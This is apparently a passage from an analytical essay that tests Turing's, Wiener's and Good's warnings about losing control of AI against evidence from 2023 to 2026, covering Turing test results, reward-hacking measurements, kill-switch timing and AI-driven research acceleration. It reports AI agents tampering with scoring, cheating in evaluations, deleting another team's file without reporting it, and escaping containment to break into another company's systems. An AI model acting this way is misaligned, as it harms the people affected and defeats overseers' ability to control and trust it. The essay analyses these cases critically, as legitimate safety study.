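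The hundred-year forecast now looks too cautious. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had people in Finland question ChatGPT 5.2 and a human side by side, in Finnish, about anything they liked. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail. Many judges took slang as a sign of a human, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right.

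Thirty-six games is a small sample, but the result is some evidence against Denning. Segersven and Henttonen argue that passing as a member of a community usually requires the tacit knowledge people gain by living in it. They also mention an earlier test among rock climbers that fits Denning's view better. In that test, the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

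Gonçalves rejects this way of scoring the prediction. He reads the 30 per cent as a round figure representing a cultural change, because Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Even on that reading Turing got the date wrong, since Denning was still calling machines unintelligent in 2026, in the subtitle *Escaping the Yoke of Unintelligent Machines*.

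Gonçalves also denies that anyone has run a real Turing test, because Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse without special coaching. In the Manchester talk, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it turned out as somebody intended. A prompt that supplies a human persona looks like coaching. Segersven and Henttonen partly avoided the problem by letting the model write its own prompt, though they told it how long its answers should be.

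Turing wrote in 1950 that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". He seems to have expected people to check. The results make him a good authority on what machines could do but a poor one on when they would do it. He was right, against most of his contemporaries, that a computer could hold its own in conversation, but he set one date more than twenty years too early and the other more than twenty years too late. An advocate who quotes him to show that the danger is urgent is relying on his judgement about timing.

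### Lists of failed forecasts

Many other experts have got the date wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts of when AI would arrive varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. Credentials could even mislead, since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which founded the field, would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time but was very inaccurate, while Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from outside the field, proved prescient.

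Armstrong and colleagues separate dated forecasts from "scenarios", which state what will follow if certain conditions hold. Their example of a dated forecast is Turing's, which they shorten to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", leaving out the 30 per cent figure they include on their first page. They also examined a paper in which Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend towards certain dangerous behaviours, and judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Turing's line about control is also reasonable as a warning, but it becomes overconfident if its hedges are removed.

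Sceptics have collected predictions about AI that failed. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) draws on an account of such predictions since the 1950s by two business professors, Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, and argues that they take money and energy away from more promising innovations. One prediction, from 1970, was that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The article also includes Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, which was then still eight years away.

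The online catalogue Boys Who Cried AI attributes the 1970 forecast to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and lists it with 36 others. Despite the catalogue's name, its preface gives the purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication". The list is a good reason to distrust dates that eminent people confidently predict, including the living experts whom advocates cite. It includes Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would do better than radiologists within five years.

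These lists have their own selection problem. The catalogue contains forecasts that failed and forecasts that are still open, but none that came true, so readers can't use it to work out how often forecasters are right. A late event can also look like one that will never happen. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39.

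Advocates can reply that a missed date does not refute a conditional argument. Boys Who Cried AI correctly marks Good's twentieth-century forecast as incorrect, but his account of what an ultraintelligent machine would do has no date. The reply is sound, but if nobody has built such a machine, events have not confirmed the argument either. An advocate who gives up the date also gives up the claim that the danger is urgent. Some conditional claims, including Turing's "it would not take long", depend on the author's judgement rather than an argument that readers can check, so Turing's record with dates counts against his claim.

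### The charge of recent hype

The quotations are most useful against people who say that fear of AI is recent hype or company marketing. Suspicion of motives is common. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reports that many sceptics dismiss everyone who says AI isn't fake as a self-interested liar. Luu responds by disclosing investments that include no particular stake in AI companies. Steamed Hams, a website that records broken AI promises, has a category for claims that a model is too dangerous to release, next to one for faked demonstrations.

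Turing died in 1954 and Wiener in 1964, long before there were any modern AI companies to advertise. One genuine sentence from either man is therefore enough to refute the claim that the companies invented the worry, and even a badly trimmed quotation will usually do. The author does not have to be right or independent of the others, and it doesn't matter that somebody went looking for the sentence, because a single example disproves the claim that nobody worried before.

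This defence does not rule out companies using the fear to advertise now. An old idea can still help to sell a product, and Turing's motives are not evidence of a chief executive's motives in 2026. There was also hype about "electronic brains" in 1951, when Turing was trying to win the public over. A sceptic can accept that the worry is old and answer that people have been exaggerating the power of computers for 75 years.

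Other sceptics make an objection that advocates cannot answer by pointing out that the worry is old. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport responded to several Anthropic employees who had said that the types of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. His first point was that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Whether he is right depends on what their systems can do, and nobody can learn that from a talk given in 1951.

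## Whether the authors' conditions fit AI systems of 2023 to 2026

To apply Turing's, Wiener's or Good's sentence to existing AI, an advocate has to show by observation, such as tests of AI systems, that its condition holds now. The old texts cannot show this. The advocate also needs a reason to believe that the consequence follows, and the writer's fame is a weak reason.

If a test shows that present AI systems meet the condition in a quoted sentence, the argument depends on the test and on the reasons given for the claim, and is equally strong whoever wrote it. If the systems do not meet the condition, the sentence does not apply to them, though it may still be true of later ones.

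The three conditions can be restated as checkable questions. Have machines that learn outstripped human powers, and in which fields? Do AI systems pursue an imitation of the purpose people gave them, and can people step in before the damage is done? Do machines design better machines? The answers for 2023, when most of the advocacy began, are quite different from those for the end of 2026.

### Turing: which powers machines have outstripped

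In 2023 learning machines had outstripped people in a few narrow fields, though less securely than it seemed. Russell told the Senate in writing that neural networks had reached roughly human level in recognising speech, translating and recognising objects. The best Go programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, but Russell's research group had shown that an average player could beat them with an unusual, legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Go was one of the games Turing had proposed for educating his machine, so this weakness affected the kind of learning he had in mind. Language models wrote fluently but could not reliably add long numbers. Turing's phrase "outstrip our feeble powers" did not describe ChatGPT, as Russell's own account of its weaknesses made clear.

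By late 2026 machines had surpassed people in some of the hardest intellectual work. OpenAI has announced progress on long-open problems in fields such as geometry, cryptography and complexity (the study of how much computing a problem needs). Comparing machines with people here doesn't require a test score, because people had tried these problems and not solved them.

Some of this work contained mistakes. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs that a computer can check step by step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A computer check would catch that kind of error, so the formal proofs are the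 firmest evidence that machines have outstripped people in mathematics.

The same generation of models still often fails at office tasks. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench in November 2026 to test AI agents on 100 everyday tasks. Each agent gets a short request and a realistic workspace with emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. Agents running on the leading models failed four tasks in ten on average. An agent that does nine-tenths of a task still fails it, and a hurried office worker would presumably fail some of the tasks too.

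Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compared models with people more directly. They gave the models work that their employer, the research group Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of human staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. AI had failed every task in February, when a colleague tried to hand over his own job. The tasks come from a single organisation, and a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the work was usable as it stood.

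Hong and colleagues also explain why benchmarks (standard tests of AI) tend to make models look more capable than they are. Benchmark designers often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, and often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the test. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to grade, which may help to explain why AI systems did well in mathematics while still making mistakes with receipts.

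Turing did not specify which powers machines must outstrip before people should expect them to take control. The condition now holds if he meant a mathematician's powers, but not if he meant all human powers. Taking control would probably depend less on proving theorems than on carrying out a long plan in a disorderly setting full of other people's documents and decisions, which is closer to what ShellBench tests. But a machine might not need every human ability to gain power, and 65 per cent is a large improvement on failing everything eight months earlier.

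An advocate arguing that machines have outstripped people in some fields can therefore cite the mathematics, and Turing's sentence adds little to it. The step from outstripping people to controlling them needs separate support. Turing gave two reasons for it, that machines would not die and that they could converse with each other, and both now describe ordinary engineering. A company can store a model indefinitely, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) counts "subagents" that its researchers' agents start for themselves. Although machines have both advantages, the same report states that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

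### Wiener: whether systems pursue an imitation of the purpose

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what people wanted. This is very close to Wiener's "colorful imitation" of a purpose.

Russell argued that software trained to maximize clicks learns to manipulate people, but in 2023 the evidence for this in everyday products was indirect. He relied on theoretical analysis and simulations, and complained that the secrecy of social media companies prevented the large experiments that could test his claim.

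Three years later, people outside the big AI companies were measuring reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its point, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Each model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

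Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most published safety data come from the developers' own tests, so an outside comparison is useful.

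One of Faisal's examples could have come from Wiener's article. Someone asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Free space was an imitation of the purpose, because people want free space without losing anything they need. Like the owner of the bottle factory, the other team would have learned of the problem only after the damage was done, when it went to use the file.

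Gray Swan's averages cover 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. The whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario, although the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash could not. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that nobody can train a model on them, but this makes it harder for readers to judge how tempting the shortcuts were.

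A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating when people run agents often. If a company ran 100 tasks like those in the test, and each run carried an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

At 4.1 per cent per run, the chance of at least one shortcut in a hundred runs would be about 98 per cent. Wiener advised being "quite sure" of the purpose, and a developer could hardly claim that for a hundred runs of even the best model in the test. Real tasks may offer fewer shortcuts, which would lower the true figures.

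Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tasks in which models had to find hidden strings inside simulated computer systems by a defined route. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of cases. That figure is not meaningfully comparable with Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent because the tasks, models and rules were different.

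NIST, the US government's standards institute, was unusually clear about the limits of its study of cheating by AI models. People reviewed every case of successful cheating that its software found, but the software could have missed some. NIST therefore asked readers to treat the figures as detections by its current tool, and not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". An advocate who quotes such a figure without that warning omits a qualification, much as others did when quoting Turing.

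AISI also points out that a model can look more capable than it is if it cheats by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the task. Some of the evidence that machines have outstripped people could therefore reflect cheating. This worry applies much more to ordinary benchmarks than to formal proofs.

Going from shared storage to disasters requires a further inference. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes it by quoting the view that such cheating points to worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This view has some experimental support. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study of August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But Gray Swan's test measures only how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, and that rate doesn't show whether a model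 would cheat less, or hide it better, when more is at stake.

### Wiener: whether people can intervene in time

The chatbots of 2023 mostly responded only when someone typed a prompt. A person could read each answer before acting on it, so Wiener's condition about speed did not hold for them, even if their purposes were flawed. In his testimony, Russell mentioned an early exception, Auto-GPT, a project that had enabled GPT-4 to plan and carry out several steps without human input at each step.

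Agents of that kind were in everyday use by 2026, so the time people need to stop one began to matter. They can do it only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where the terms on the left are the times it takes to notice that something is wrong, to decide what to do, and to stop the machine, and the term on the right is the time the machine takes to do harm that nobody can undo. Wiener's driver hits the wall because the left side is too large, even though his brakes work.

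OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the figure applies to research jobs. The report adds that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop removes the time a person needs to decide, but only for problems that somebody has anticipated.

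People still have to notice other problems and decide how to respond. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule from August 2026 under which the company would halt the process if staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm. An agent can delete a large file with one command. At an invented rate of one command every two seconds, it could issue about 17 commands in 35 seconds and about 900 in 30 minutes.

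OpenAI has not said how many seconds it takes to notice a problem, and noticing may be the hardest part to shorten. In its September report, the company acknowledged that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor". The agent that deleted the shared file did not report the deletion, so the people affected lacked what Wiener called "the data to intervene".

Systems for stopping AI have also failed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in September. OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on 9 November, according to the company's news page, *Safety*. The 35-second figure came nine days later, so it reflects a recent repair, not a long record of successful stops.

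In Wiener's full sentence, people who cannot rely on stopping the machine can rely instead on being sure of its purpose. OpenAI does not claim to be sure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases, the structured arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a system is acceptably safe, as an aspiration. The company admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

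Whether Wiener's condition holds in late 2026 therefore depends on the job. It holds for an agent that can do irreversible harm in seconds while nobody is watching, but not for a long training run that monitors follow closely. Wiener's advice to look at both the purpose and the time available is useful, but people can find out which machines it applies to only by testing them. Engineers can also change which machines it applies to by shortening any of the three times.

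### Good: whether machines design better machines

Nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by Good's definition in 2023 or in 2026, since even the models of late 2026 still fail at office tasks. Good's sentence about an intelligence explosion therefore does not describe present systems. However, machines well short of ultraintelligence now help design their successors, a situation Good does not discuss in his famous paragraph.

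AI systems did very little AI research and development in 2023. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led under 1 per cent of such work at the company in February 2026, so the share in 2023 can hardly have been larger.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) covers work that the company's researchers hand to agents, and sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. The two companies use different definitions for their figures.

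| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | tasks the agent completes with no human intervention |
| OpenAI, tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | tasks the agent completes with no human intervention |
| Anthropic, share of AI research and development | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision |

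Both companies use AI to help produce the figures. In its September report, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and that the company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The human hours are estimates too. Anthropic's index relies partly on ratings by Claude.

The Rundown AI also points out that OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated, which complicates the comparison over time. Suppose that agents' success rates stay at 70 per cent on easy tasks and 10 per cent on hard ones. If researchers raise the easy share of what they delegate from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall success rate still rises from 22 to 46 per cent. Success rates on OpenAI's real tasks differ almost as much. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs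 but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Better models probably explain some of the rise at OpenAI, but the published totals do not show how much.

Sceptics made a related point about OpenAI's September report, in which the company said that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rejects the idea that OpenAI's research had become three times faster, because running time does not measure discoveries or better models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. This is right, and OpenAI's own data support it. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least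 one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output.

By October the running time had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, a figure open to the same objection. OpenAI staff complained to the company's interviewers about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". But the interviews also contain the best evidence for something like Good's loop. Staff credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

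METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the central figures, Anthropic gained an extra 0.9 years of progress in a year, and AI would account for about 0.7 years of that gain.

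This is the nearest thing to a test of Good's mechanism, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. There was no comparison group of researchers working without AI. A single doubling of the rate is also well short of an explosion, which would require the rate to keep rising.

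News reports soon left out qualifications from the finding. METR wrote that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models about twice as fast on "well-specified tasks". The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, states that the company is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits both "likely" and the kind of task, which matters because progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. A recent measurement can lose its qualifications as quickly as an old quotation, but readers can check this one against METR's report, which is a month old and free to read.

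METR also treated speed and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who wants Congress to act on automated AI research can cite that judgement, with its doubts, without relying on Good. They could also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who, unlike Good, has seen the machines. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September the chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

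### Judging a 2023 citation by 2026 evidence

Whether advocates were right to quote Turing in 2023 depends on what they had reason to believe at the time. Machines have now solved problems that defeated mathematicians, but a prediction can come true even when the reason for believing it was bad. Later progress also doesn't make up for an omitted hedge. When Russell left out "it seems probable" in July 2023, he made Turing sound surer than Turing was.

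Judging the claims of 2023 by the events of 2026 would also embarrass the advocates. Russell had told the Senate that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. If the mathematical results of 2026 support his quotation from Turing, they also count against his judgement of language models. He could reply that he had said conceptual breakthroughs were needed and that developers have since found some, though it is debatable whether the newer training methods qualify. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that rounds of AI improvement could eventually take weeks or hours instead of years, but METR estimated that progress at one leading company in 2026 was about twice as fast as before.

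Sceptics cannot use hindsight either. Someone who said in 2023 that language models were bad at arithmetic and could not plan described them accurately. The failures on ShellBench in 2026 do not show that this person was right to expect those weaknesses to last.

Russell's 2023 written testimony to the Senate gave senators a better source than Turing on how soon the conditions might hold. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in the same month that chatbots still lacked planning, reasoning and memory, that his company was working hard on all three, and that the chatbots of the day would look trivial within perhaps a couple of years. Hassabis had a product to promote, which is a reason for caution, but he named the missing abilities and gave a rough date, so anyone could check his forecast in 2025.

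By March 2025 researchers had also measured a trend in AI capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. It forecast that within a decade agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, and that this would hold even if its absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of 10. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a system that could carry out, under human direction, some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is early progress towards the forecast, though in October agents working alone still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Policymakers can check each year whether the trend still holds, whereas Turing's "at some stage" is too vague to test.
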